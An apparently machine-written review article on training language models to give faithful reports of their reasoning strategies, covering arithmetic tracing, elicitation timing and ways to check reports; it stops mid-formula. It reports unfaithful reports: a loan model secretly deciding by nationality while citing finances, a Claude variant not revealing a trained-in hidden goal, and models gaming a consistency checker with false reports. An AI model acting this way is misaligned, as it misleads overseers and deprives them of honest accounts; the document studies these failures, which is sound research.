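# Training language models to report their reasoning strategies and rewarding reports that match their outputs

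## What a strategy report is and why it may be wrong

People often ask language models how they arrived at an answer, and researchers call the reply a self-explanation. One kind names a procedure, such as adding in columns, recalling a fact from memory, eliminating options, or following a hint in the question. These explanations can sound plausible but be false. Researchers have therefore begun to train models to give better ones by rewarding a model only when its explanation matches its output. Most of the experiments date from 2025 and 2026, and most deal with something simpler than a full procedure, such as which cue in a question changed the answer.

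### One sum, two methods

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59 and answer in one word. It answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Schools teach this method, but when the researchers traced the computation inside the model, they found a different one.

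Two paths ran in parallel. One made a rough estimate, in which components that respond to numbers of about the right size together indicated a sum near 92. The other handled only the last digits. A component that responds to "something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9" activated another that stands for a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The researchers found the same components behind the answer when they traced the longer conversation, which included the question about method.

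A *strategy* is the procedure that produced an answer, here a rough estimate plus a last-digit lookup. A *strategy report* is the model's own statement of its strategy. If the model has to pick the statement from a fixed list, so that a program can score it, the report is a *strategy label*. A report is *faithful* if it describes what actually produced the answer and *plausible* if it sounds right to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard statement of this distinction and warn that authors often conflate the two. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Claude's report, for example, was partly faithful, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. "I knew what the last digits give and estimated the rest" would have been much more faithful, though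 still a crude summary of the computation.

Lindsey and colleagues traced a simplified stand-in for the model, and they report satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They did confirm by intervention that the lookup component affects the model's predictions. In a text where the model had to predict the year of a journal volume, they replaced the component for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, and the prediction moved from 1995 to 1998. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* provides similar evidence from other models. It finds that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each recognise a pattern in the numbers and make matching answers more likely.

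Whether models compute a carry is less settled. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied Olmo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published intermediate versions from its training. Simple classifiers could detect the carry in the model's internal activity, but attempts to flip it mostly failed. One method produced the answer expected from a flipped carry in at most 12.5% of 64 test pairs, and another never produced it. Dalton doubts that the addition circuits found so far fully explain how models add. So something like a carry may exist inside a model that does not add in columns. The Claude case supports only the narrower claim that the report left out the paths the tracing found and described a routine the tracing did not find.

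### Three questions that are easy to confuse

There are three separate questions to ask about a model's answer and its strategy report: whether the answer is right, whether the report fits the answer (meaning that the reported steps would lead to it), and whether the model used the reported strategy to produce the answer. For 36 + 59, the answer was right and the report fit it, but as far as the tracing shows, the model didn't use the reported strategy.

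The replies can come apart in other ways. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a model that works out the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment and reaches the right perimeter. The answer is right, but the written steps do not lead to it. They also imagine a prompt that contains a false line, 5 + 12 + 13 = 32, which the model copies. If the model then reported that it had taken the figure from the prompt, the report would be faithful and the answer would still be wrong. (Barez and colleagues themselves reserve "faithful" for explanations that are also sound reasoning. The narrower sense is more useful here, because a developer wants to hear about bad strategies too.)

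A reader with a calculator can check whether the answer is right and whether the steps lead to it, but cannot tell from reading the report whether the model took those steps. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge that would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A correct answer also does not show which strategy produced it. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) gives 49 × 51 as a product suited to rounding to a nearby base and then compensating (50 × 50 is 2,500, less 1 is 2,499). Long multiplication gives 2,499 as well.

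A report can also be correct by luck. A model that always reports column addition will be correct whenever it adds in columns. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) therefore separates accuracy, whether a report describes the internal state correctly, from grounding, whether the report would change if that state changed. Only a grounded report is informative when the model does something unusual.

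### What a faithful report would be good for

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) examines small Llama models fine-tuned on arithmetic, whose accuracy collapses on numbers with more digits than those in their training data. Column addition works for numbers of any length, so a user who reads "I carried the 1" has a reason to trust the model with longer numbers. That trust is misplaced if the model was matching patterns that work only for short ones.

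A false report leads engineers to look for the wrong fault when debugging. Barez and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the written explanation reads "no obstacles ahead". The engineers look for a failure in detection, but the fault is in classification.

Auditors face a harder problem, because the model may not disclose the strategy they most want to know about. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a variant of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model did not readily reveal the goal when asked directly, but researchers found signs of it by inspecting the model's internals. Inspection is much slower than reading a one-sentence report, however. Anthropic estimated that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words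 took a few hours of human effort.

A doctor can check a model's textbook argument for a diagnosis on its merits, even if the model actually matched the patient to similar cases from its training data. Barez and colleagues grant this, and a plausible argument does seem enough for checking one diagnosis. The argument doesn't, however, help the doctor predict what the model will do with a patient whose case only looks familiar. Even so, in a sample of 1,000 recent papers that use written reasoning, Barez and colleagues counted 244 that treat it as showing how the model works internally, including 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems.

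### Why ordinary training does not secure it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. In the first and largest stage, next-token prediction, the training program goes through a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters to make each actual next token more probable. This process doesn't prescribe a method of addition, so the model may learn any method that makes "95" likely after "36 + 59 =".

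Many models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. These steps can help produce the answer, because each written token feeds into the computation of the next, but the answer doesn't always depend on them. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, and the model still gave 12. A strategy report, by contrast, is meant to describe how the model reached its answer, and it may come afterwards. Claude gave its one-word answer without writing any intermediate steps.

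Two further kinds of training usually follow. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect examples of good replies and adjust the parameters to make those replies more probable, token by token. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates several replies itself, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and the update makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Suppose a model produces 95, 85, 95 and 96 for our sum, and the rule gives one point for a correct answer. The update makes both replies of 95 more likely, however the model computed them.

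Anthropic suggests that the model gives the schoolbook reply because it learns to explain arithmetic by simulating explanations that people wrote, but has to learn mental arithmetic directly, without such guidance. A person asked "how did you get that?" would describe carrying the 1, so that is the most natural text to follow the question. Supervised fine-tuning on human explanations strengthens this tendency. Jacovi and Goldberg had already pointed out that training a system on explanations written by people makes its explanations plausible but doesn't guarantee that they are faithful.

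Rewarding correct answers does not obviously help either. Dalton compared versions of Olmo-3 from successive training stages and found that chains of thought written by the version after reinforcement learning led to more correct answers, even when earlier versions read them. Yet the carry could be read from the model's internals only about as well as before. The written reasoning had become more useful, but Dalton does not claim that it described the model's computation more accurately.

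Some researchers think the problem has a more fundamental cause than the choice of training data. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces a self-explanation by the same process as any other prediction, without access to information about that process. Barez and colleagues add that a transformer, the standard design for language models, computes along many paths at once, so a single line of prose can describe at most one of them.

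These arguments are probably too strong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's self-explanations help a second model predict what the first will do, and that for the best models they correct roughly a third of the wrong predictions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to describe internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, and found that Llama itself generally learned the task better than a different model did. Describing single components is much simpler than describing a full strategy, but the result suggests that a model can learn to report on its own workings when it is trained to do so.

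### The training loop, and where it can fail

Training a model by imitation requires correct reports to imitate, but *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that fully faithful explanations are unavailable and builds approximate ones instead. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a way to pass or fail each report. The *checker* is the program, model or experiment that tests whether a report and an output agree, and the *consistency reward* is the reward that depends on its result.

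One round of the loop begins with a question, say 36 + 59 again, and a list of strategy labels: column addition, recall from memory, and estimate plus last digit. The choice of question matters because if every strategy on the list gives 95, the checker cannot tell from the answer alone which one the model used.

Asking a model to report its reasoning strategy may change how it reaches its answer.

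A strategy report may be wrong because the list of strategies the model chooses from lacks the one it used, or because the model used two at once. A model that can see its own answer can also work backwards to a strategy that would produce it, even if it used a different one. To prevent this, *Self-CTRL* (2026) has the model describe its behaviour in one context and act in another, and neither context includes text from the other.

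The check is the hardest step to get right. A checker that only reads the text can only test whether the reported steps lead to 95. Column addition does, so the schoolbook account would pass even if the model used another method. To catch this, the checker needs other evidence, such as how the answers change when the question changes, or what happens inside the model. Even with that evidence, it measures only a proxy for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that different proxies rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

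The verdict is turned into a reward. If that reward depended only on whether the report matched the output, the model would earn the full amount for giving the wrong answer 85 and truthfully reporting that it had dropped the carry. Developers want correct answers as well as honest reports, so the reward also has to account for correctness, and the two aims can conflict.

Finally, the update makes the rewarded output more probable. Agreement can rise because the reports describe the model's real strategy more accurately, or because the model starts using the strategy it reports. Either would make the reports more faithful. Agreement can also rise through *gaming*, where the model learns wording that gets past the checker and earns the reward even though the report is false, empty or irrelevant. A developer cannot tell from the reward alone which of these has happened. The update also changes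 the model that the report describes, so a description that was correct before training may be wrong afterwards. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the described model fixed and training a separate copy to describe it.

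## How the report is elicited and what it can draw on

A developer can ask a language model to report its strategy before it answers, after it answers in the same conversation, or in a new conversation that doesn't contain the answer. The model draws on its parameters and its *context*, the text available to it as it writes. When the developer asks for the report affects what is in the context, and therefore what the model could base the report on.

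### Before the answer

A model that must report its strategy before answering can draw only on the question, so its report is a prediction or a plan. If it writes "column addition" before it adds 36 and 59, it may add in columns because those words are in its context. The report would then be faithful, but the developer would not learn how the model adds when it isn't asked to report a strategy.

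Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, measured this kind of steering with reports of attitudes and intentions, which are simpler than strategies. They gave 11 models a questionnaire about how they meant to behave and then a task, such as a test of sycophancy modelled on Asch's conformity experiments. On that test, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.47 when the questionnaire and task were in the same conversation, and −0.07, indistinguishable from zero, when they were in separate conversations. The questionnaire answers stayed fairly similar across the two set-ups but the behaviour did not, so the earlier answers had apparently been shaping the behaviour. On a test of honesty, separating the conversations lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.53, so the steering depends on the task.

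Researchers call the two orders explain-then-predict and predict-then-explain. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* that models tend to be more confident in their answers when they write the explanation first. They also distinguish two meanings of "faithful". Text is *causally faithful* if the answer depends on it, which is possible only when the text comes before the answer. Text is *explanatorily faithful* if it describes how the model decided, which a report can do before or after the answer. So far, "faithful" has had this second meaning.

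Putting the explanation before the answer can make the two more consistent, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes, but it can reduce accuracy somewhat. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tried both orders on five datasets. The order significantly affected GPT-4's accuracy on three of them, mostly in favour of answering first, but did not significantly affect Gemini 1.5's on any. For models that handle images as well as text, *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (Liang, Rippe and colleagues, 2026) found that only larger models could reliably reason first, and that answering first led to fewer formatting errors, which matter when a program has to read the label.

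A model may decide on its answer before it finishes writing out its reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect its final answer while it was still reasoning. The models sometimes kept writing after they had the answer. Stopping them early saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.

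### Loan decisions and the attribute behind them

*Do models say what they learn?*, a preliminary study, examined whether a model that learns a rule in reinforcement learning comes to state that rule in the reasoning it writes before answering. The researchers checked whether this reasoning mentioned the one attribute that decided the answer, and did not ask for a separate report.

Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, received short descriptions of loan applicants that gave their age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. It was prompted to analyze each application step by step and then recommend approval or rejection. In the main run, the correct recommendation was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points, and the right format and a valid answer earned up to half a point each. The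 reward did not depend on which factors the model cited in its reasoning.

The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps, and on 2,000 new applicants its recommendations followed nationality about 99.5% of the time. The model never gave nationality as a factor in its reasoning. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of responses, compared with 42.8% before training, typically in a recap of the applicant's details. In one test, the researchers described the same 65-year-old administrator twice, changing only the nationality. His expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model approved the loan for the Canadian, calling the deficit minor, but rejected it for the American, citing financial strain.

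The reasoning did affect the recommendation, however. The researchers took 1,200 responses that did not mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt, kept the original reasoning and had the model produce the recommendation again. About 85% of recommendations stayed the same. So the reasoning was largely causally faithful, because the recommendation depended on it, and explanatorily unfaithful, because it left out what had decided the matter. (The 85% is less impressive than it looks. Reasoning that ends by calling the applicant likely to repay leaves the recommendation little to decide.)

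The researchers repeated the experiment with rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and net income. The model learned all of them except a rule to approve only applicants whose highest qualification was a high school degree. A second model, GPT-4o mini, judged whether each response mentioned the deciding attribute and whether it used that attribute to justify the recommendation. Mentions of gender rose from about 75% to about 98%, but how often responses used the deciding attribute as a justification changed little for any rule. That rate stayed modest for most rules, with the main exception being net income, which the model already discussed often before training.

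Training made responses that used the attribute slightly more common if they had more often been correct before training, and slightly rarer if they had more often been wrong. The researchers suggest that the model never came to cite nationality because it had never done so before training, so there was nothing to reinforce. A consistency reward likewise cannot reinforce a true report that the model never produces.

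The study used one chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality or gender. The rules were simple enough to apply without reasoning. The judge evaluated each response in isolation, so it could not detect that the model called a deficit trivial in one case and decisive in the next. The researchers therefore think their figures probably overstate how faithful the reasoning was.

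### After the answer, in the same conversation

When a model reports its strategy after answering, its context contains the question, the answer and any reasoning it wrote. The report could be an inference from this text. It could also draw on traces of the actual computation, because a transformer keeps intermediate results from earlier tokens and can use them when it writes later ones. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* excludes inferences from the text from its definition of introspection, even when they are correct. A correct report made after the answer is evidence of access to the computation only if a reader of the same text could not have guessed it.

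Human reports have similar weaknesses. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed psychological experiments and argued that people explain their judgments by applying general theories about what would plausibly cause them. Such reports are correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001), in *Telling stories*, examined verbal reports of strategies in arithmetic, where asking people for their strategy can change what they report or how they solve the problem.

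Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate states such as how happy they were from 0 to 9, and used probes to measure the same states before and after the question. The question shifted the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and so did a question about the length of the previous reply. Where ratings and probe readings were significantly related, readings taken after the question explained 13.6% of the variation in ratings, while those taken before it explained only 2.0%. A mood rating is very different from a strategy report, and a later question cannot change how the model has already added two numbers. Still, the result suggests that a report may reflect the model's state while it answers the question about itself, rather than the state the developer wants to know about.

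### In a new conversation

The developer starts a new conversation, describes a kind of question, and asks how the model deals with it. The model no longer has its earlier answer or the intermediate results behind it, so any information specific to itself has to come from its parameters. A correct report can therefore describe a habit, such as estimating a sum and then fixing the last digit, but not what happened on one occasion.

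In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) similarly distinguish stored self-knowledge from monitoring a computation while it runs. Models can acquire such self-knowledge late. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to choose by hidden preference weights, and it learned to choose well long before it could report the weights accurately.

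Removing the answer doesn't prevent guessing, because the question itself may suggest the strategy. Singh and colleagues require *privileged access*, meaning that a report must depend on information from the model's internal states that the input alone could not supply. They re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text matched the models' accuracy. When Singh and colleagues changed the labels so that they no longer tracked the meaning of the text, the models did barely better than always choosing the most common label. The equivalent control for a strategy report is to ask an outsider to guess the strategy from the question alone. Most people would guess rounding for 49 × 51, so a model's report that it rounded is very weak evidence of privileged access.

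*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) suggests that this control is necessary, because it finds that models' descriptions of their own behaviour fit other models about as well as they fit the models that gave them. The descriptions were also highly stable, with reliability between 0.8 and 0.95, so a developer who repeated the question would have got a consistent but uninformative answer. In experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues, only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still showed a clearly positive overall link between reports and behaviour when the two came from separate conversations.

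### Four tasks that two models learned

Emil Ryd and colleagues asked for reports both in the same conversation and in a new one in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a study they posted on the forum LessWrong. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to answer without writing any reasoning. There were four tasks:

- **Sorting.** The model put four to eight whole numbers in increasing order.
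- **Table lookup.** One table matched Greek letters to numbers and another matched numbers to colours. Given two letters, the model had to find their numbers, subtract the smaller from the larger and name the colour for the result. The instructions never mentioned subtraction, and both tables changed with every example, so the model could not memorise the answers.
- **A grid game.** Two pieces moved one square at a time on a 4 × 4 board. A piece could capture its opponent only when it moved from a "hot" square, and the hot squares formed a checkerboard pattern. The researchers had invented the game, so the models had no earlier knowledge of it.
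- **Chess puzzles.** The model gave the first move of the solution.

After the model answered, the researchers asked it in the same conversation to justify its answer. For every task except chess, they also asked it in a separate conversation to explain the task's rules. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the rules, graded the replies.

Accuracy rose on all four tasks, but on chess and the grid game the explanations did not improve. The models invented reasons, such as that a move was valid if the square between the two pieces was hot. On sorting, both models could usually state the rule, though they sometimes said they had ordered the numbers as text, by length and then alphabetically. They also justified their sorted lists well, but this is weak evidence because the sorted list was already in the context and the rule is easy to infer from it.

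A model can sometimes report its strategy correctly just by guessing. In one variant of the table task, the model had to add the two numbers instead of subtracting them. After training, it stated the rule correctly a substantial fraction of the time, but it had guessed addition at a similar rate before any training. Its correct reports were therefore no evidence that it had learned to describe what it was doing. The same may be true of sorting, where increasing order is the obvious guess. Experiments that train strategy reports need to measure how often the model gives the correct report before it has learned the strategy.

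The researchers also trained both models on the grid game with reinforcement learning, this time letting them reason in words before each move. Both learned to play, but not to state the correct rules or give correct reasons for their moves. Before training, both had said they did not know the rules. Afterwards, Llama gave wrong rules, while gpt-oss-20b still said it did not know them.

Ryd and colleagues are cautious about these results because the models had learned the tasks narrowly and often did notably worse on slight variations, such as inserting a new number into a sorted list. Such narrow knowledge may be hard to put into words, and the models may not have been following any strategy that a person would recognise. Training also damaged the models' ability to write. The researchers mixed in ordinary instruction data to prevent this, but the models still struggled to write coherent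 explanations after the long chess training, and without that data they could not write them at all. A bad explanation of a chess move may therefore reflect an inability to say anything sensible about chess.

Learning to do a task did not teach either of these two models to explain it. The tasks were simple and the models small, so a larger model might do better. The researchers propose training the chess model to give explanations that a judge finds correct about the board, then testing it on unrelated introspection tasks. They had not tried this, and they acknowledge that a correct explanation of a move need not be the model's own reason for it.

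### Free text or a list of labels

A free-text report can describe a strategy the developer did not anticipate, such as estimating a sum and looking up its last digit, but someone then has to decide what the text claims. In *Do models say what they learn?*, it was unclear whether a response that listed the deciding attribute among several factors counted as stating the rule.

Having the model choose its strategy from a list of labels avoids the problem, but the list can give hints. In the table task, a list that included "subtract the numbers" would have given the model the rule it was supposed to state. A blind guess among four equally likely labels is right a quarter of the time. If the only options had been column addition, recall and elimination, Claude would have had to choose a false label for its method of adding 36 and 59.

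A model can also know more than a single label shows. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), researchers altered the internal activity of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on some trials and asked it whether anything had changed. The model gave the same answer every time, so its answers distinguished altered from unaltered trials no better than chance, which is 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Its confidence in those answers scored 0.647, because it was less confident on altered trials. A developer could similarly record the probability the model gives each strategy label. Martorell and Bianchi did this with their ratings, averaging the ten digits weighted by their probabilities instead of taking the one digit the model produced. But a model that gives two strategies equal probability may have used both, or may not know which one it used.

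Adding "mixed" and "cannot tell" to the list lets the model distinguish these cases. "Mixed" could mean that two strategies produced one answer together or that the model uses different strategies on different attempts. To report the second kind accurately, the model would need information about how its strategies vary across attempts. *SelfReflect* tested a simpler ability, summarising the range of answers a model might give. It found that models could not do this by reasoning about it or after fine-tuning, but it also found a setting in which their summaries were faithful. "Mixed" is also hard to disprove because models compute along many paths at once, so a model could report it every time without giving the developer any information. Requiring the model to name the two strategies it combined would give the checker something to test, but even four strategies would make six possible pairs.

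Allowing the answer "cannot tell" means the model doesn't have to invent a strategy, but how well this works in training depends on the reward for that answer. Suppose there are three strategies, and a correct label scores one point and a wrong one scores zero. A model with no information averages a third of a point by guessing, so training will favour guessing unless "cannot tell" scores more than that. If it scores 0.6, the model does better to choose it whenever its best label has less than a 60% chance of being right, and the developer loses some reports that would probably have been correct. Even an honest "cannot tell" may be of little use. When gpt-oss-20b reported that it did not know the rules of the grid game, that may have been true of what it could put into words, but the answer did not help explain how it chose its moves.

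## Checking a strategy label against text and behaviour

Suppose a model has added two numbers and picked "column addition" from a list of strategy labels. A checker that cannot look inside the model can compare this label with the model's chain of thought, with its errors on many similar sums, or with its answers when the question changes. The chain of thought is the easiest to check but is the weakest evidence.

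### Labelling the chain of thought

Searching for keywords is the crudest way to find a strategy in a text. In *rSIM*, Chen, Li and Niu (2025) used keywords to count nine strategies, including self-reflection and decomposition, in models' reasoning before and after training. If a reward depended on such a count, a model could earn it by writing "let me double-check" without checking anything.

*From Outcomes to Strategies* (2026) has models state a strategy in a tagged block before they reason. A program then confirms that the output contains one strategy block, one reasoning block and a final answer. It checks only the format, so a model could state one strategy, follow another and still pass.

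Other researchers give the text to a second language model, called a judge. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on 80 competition maths problems. In one, the solver must count the towers of eight cubes that a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes. The solver can get 1,260 by counting the arrangements of all nine cubes, because the first eight determine the last. Or the solver can count the towers for each possible leftover colour and add 280, 420 and 560 to get the same total. Human coders sorted published solutions into 217 strategies. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, then matched 924 model-written solutions to these strategies.

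The two judges chose the same strategy for 85.4% of the solutions, a Cohen's kappa of 0.805. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, which here is about 25%. People then reviewed 261 solutions on which the judges had agreed, and gave 84.7% of them the same label. Agreement with people is probably lower across all the solutions, because this sample left out those the judges disagreed on. The models had also written these solutions as tidy summaries, which are easier to label than a long chain of thought.

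Some disagreements come from how finely the list divides strategies. GPT-5.4 solved the tower problem by counting every possible colouring and subtracting those that used too many cubes of one colour. It called this inclusion–exclusion, but the coding scheme grouped it with the solution that treats the three leftover colours separately. A checker using the label "separate cases" could therefore mark a truthful report of "inclusion–exclusion" as wrong.

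Judges do best when the labels are few and clearly different. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) asked only whether a model had mainly tried to solve a problem or had concluded that it was unsolvable, and its judge agreed with each of two people at a kappa of 0.94. *BiasTrace* (2026) used more varied labels for reasoning behaviours linked to biased answers. Its kappa ranged from 0.30 to 0.84, and the researchers dropped two labels that scored even lower. Three small judge models in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) labelled sentences with a kappa of 0.72. They disagreed mostly over whether a model that admitted an error was correcting itself or changing strategy.

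People also find some of these labels hard to assign. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), two annotators labelled how models had reasoned about logic problems. Even after relabelling, their kappa was only 0.48 for models trained to reason at length and 0.19 for ordinary models. If people can't agree on which strategy a text shows, their labels aren't a reliable standard for checking a judge.

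A judge can also be biased towards one label. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which studied how models evaluate sources, the judge labelled 79 of 100 chains of thought as deferring to a source, while a human annotator labelled 54 that way. A consistency reward based on that judge would teach a model to report deference too often. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used a judge to sort models' responses to changes, such as a contradicted premise, into three types. Human annotators moved most of the examples they sampled from one type into another, including all 31 that involved a contradicted premise.

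Comparing two judge models might not reveal such a bias, because they may share it. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) had GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 group maths solutions by strategy. Agreement between their groupings was 0.72, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means no better than chance. That is good agreement, but a mathematician might still group the solutions differently.

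*The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to read chains of thought and propose pairs of contrasting strategies, such as top-down and bottom-up, instead of starting from a fixed list. It then merged 4,057 such pairs into six dimensions. Human annotators judged 92–97% of the results reasonable, compared with 51% for an analysis based on four standard behaviours such as backtracking. These ratings only measure plausibility, though, and an annotator who accepts "top-down" as reasonable might also have accepted "bottom-up".

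Even a perfect judge could only confirm that the report and the chain of thought describe the same strategy. In the loan experiment, a report that attributed the decision to an applicant's finances would have matched the chain of thought and passed, even though his nationality had determined the decision.

A model's final answer may not follow from its written steps. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, give the example of a model that adds 2638 and 1364 in columns. In the hundreds column, it writes 3 + 6 = 9, then states that it will write down 0 and carry 1. Its final answer is 3902, which contains the 9 instead of the 0 and omits the carry. A judge would probably still label the text as column addition.

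### Errors that reveal a strategy

A *behavioural signature* is a pattern of errors or answer changes that one strategy produces and competing strategies do not. Sums such as 147 + 255 can provide one. In column addition, 7 + 5 is 12, so 1 carries to the tens. Then 4 + 5 + 1 is 10, so 1 carries to the hundreds, where 1 + 2 + 1 gives the 4 in 402. But a model that answers without intermediate steps writes the 4 first, so it has to account for a carry that starts two columns to the right.

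*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) proposes that models look only one column ahead when adding. To find the first digit of 147 + 255, such a model adds 1 and 2, then checks whether the tens produce a carry. The tens digits sum to 9, so the carry depends on the ones, which the model ignores. The paper's formal version of this heuristic picks a carry of 0 or 1 at random, so half the time it gives a first digit of 3 instead of 4. For 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, which produces a carry regardless of the ones, so the heuristic always gets the first digit right. With only two numbers to add, it can fail only when the tens digits sum to 9.

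The researchers tested this on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write numbers one digit at a time. They made five sets of 100 sums that differed in where carries occurred. Both models did well on the first digit in the three sets where the tens digits alone determined the carry into the hundreds. They struggled in the two sets where the tens digits added up to 9. One had sums such as 246 + 155, where a carry from the ones passes through the tens, and the other had sums such as 256 + 142, where nothing carries. Difficulty with the second of these sets is particularly good evidence for the heuristic, because its sums are easy to do by column addition.

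Llama-3-8B writes up to three digits at once, so the researchers had it add six-digit numbers, which forced it to write each answer in two blocks. In sums like 111,382 + 111,634, the last digit of the first block depends on a carry that starts two places to its right. Llama's accuracy on that digit fell sharply, as the heuristic predicts.

If a model uses this heuristic, its accuracy should also fall as it adds more numbers at once, because the carries can be larger and a single column determines them less often. The researchers calculated that accuracy on the first digit should fall from 97.4% with two numbers to 87.8% with four. Mistral and Gemma followed the predicted decline fairly closely, though they did somewhat worse than this with eight or more numbers.

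The 97.4% is probably too high. It comes from treating the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, but 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits sum to 9, so the heuristic should get about 95% of first digits right on random numbers. Mistral scored 94.6% without a worked example in the prompt and 97.5% with one, and Gemma scored 97.1% and 98.0%. Overall accuracy therefore matches the heuristic less closely than the researchers suggest, and the errors on particular kinds of sum are better evidence. The researchers also didn't test larger models, which may look further ahead.

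A checker could use this signature to compare two strategy labels. Suppose that on sums like 147 + 255, a model that adds in columns gets the first digit wrong 2% of the time, and a model that looks one column ahead gets it wrong 50% of the time. (These rates are invented for the example.) A model answers four such sums and gets two wrong. The evidence favours the lookahead heuristic by

(0.5² × 0.5²) / (0.02² × 0.98²) = 0.0625 / 0.000384 ≈ 163 to 1.

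One error in four would favour the heuristic by only about 3 to 1, and no errors would favour column addition by about 15 to 1. The calculation assumes that the errors are independent and that these are the only two candidates. It also leaves out what the developer believed beforehand. Someone who had thought column addition 100 times more likely would end up only slightly favouring the heuristic.

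Four sums can thus provide strong evidence, but one usually can't. A correct 402 favours column addition by only about 2 to 1. Even the wrong answer 302 is ambiguous, because a model that added in columns and forgot the last carry would also produce it. A behavioural signature identifies the strategy a model uses over many problems, so it suits checking reports about habits. But if a model that usually looks one column ahead recalled one answer from memory, a truthful report of "recall" for that answer would fail the check.

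Yan and colleagues used other signatures. If a model adds in columns, its answer shouldn't depend on the order of the two numbers, and its accuracy shouldn't improve as the numbers get longer. Some of the 12 models they tested failed the order test on up to 20% of pairs, getting A + B right but B + A wrong. Many also became less accurate on numbers of four to six digits, then more accurate on numbers of eight to ten. Both results are hard to explain if the models reliably add in columns.

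They also replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99.8% to 7.5%. They take this as further evidence that the models match patterns instead of applying rules. This test is less convincing because the model also has to keep track of the new symbols, and it could fail at that even if it adds ordinary numbers column by column.

### Influence and mention

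A checker can test a report about a single answer with a *counterfactual input*, which is a changed version of the question. If a model reports that it followed a hint, the checker can remove the hint and ask again. A different answer supports the report. The same answer counts against it but doesn't disprove it, since the model may have followed the hint the first time and solved the problem properly the second time.

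Two quantities make this test precise. *Influence* (I) is 1 if the change flipped the answer and 0 otherwise. *Mention* (M) is 1 if the report mentions the feature that changed and 0 otherwise. In the loan experiment, changing one applicant's nationality from Canadian to American flipped the recommendation, so I = 1. The reasoning mentioned only his finances, so M = 0.

A report that mentioned every feature of the question would always include the influential one. To avoid rewarding this, Siegel and colleagues measure the correlation between I and M over a whole dataset and call it Phi-CCT, where CCT stands for correlational counterfactual test. Write n₁₀ for the number of cases with I = 1 and M = 0, and so on. Then

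φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √[(n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀)].

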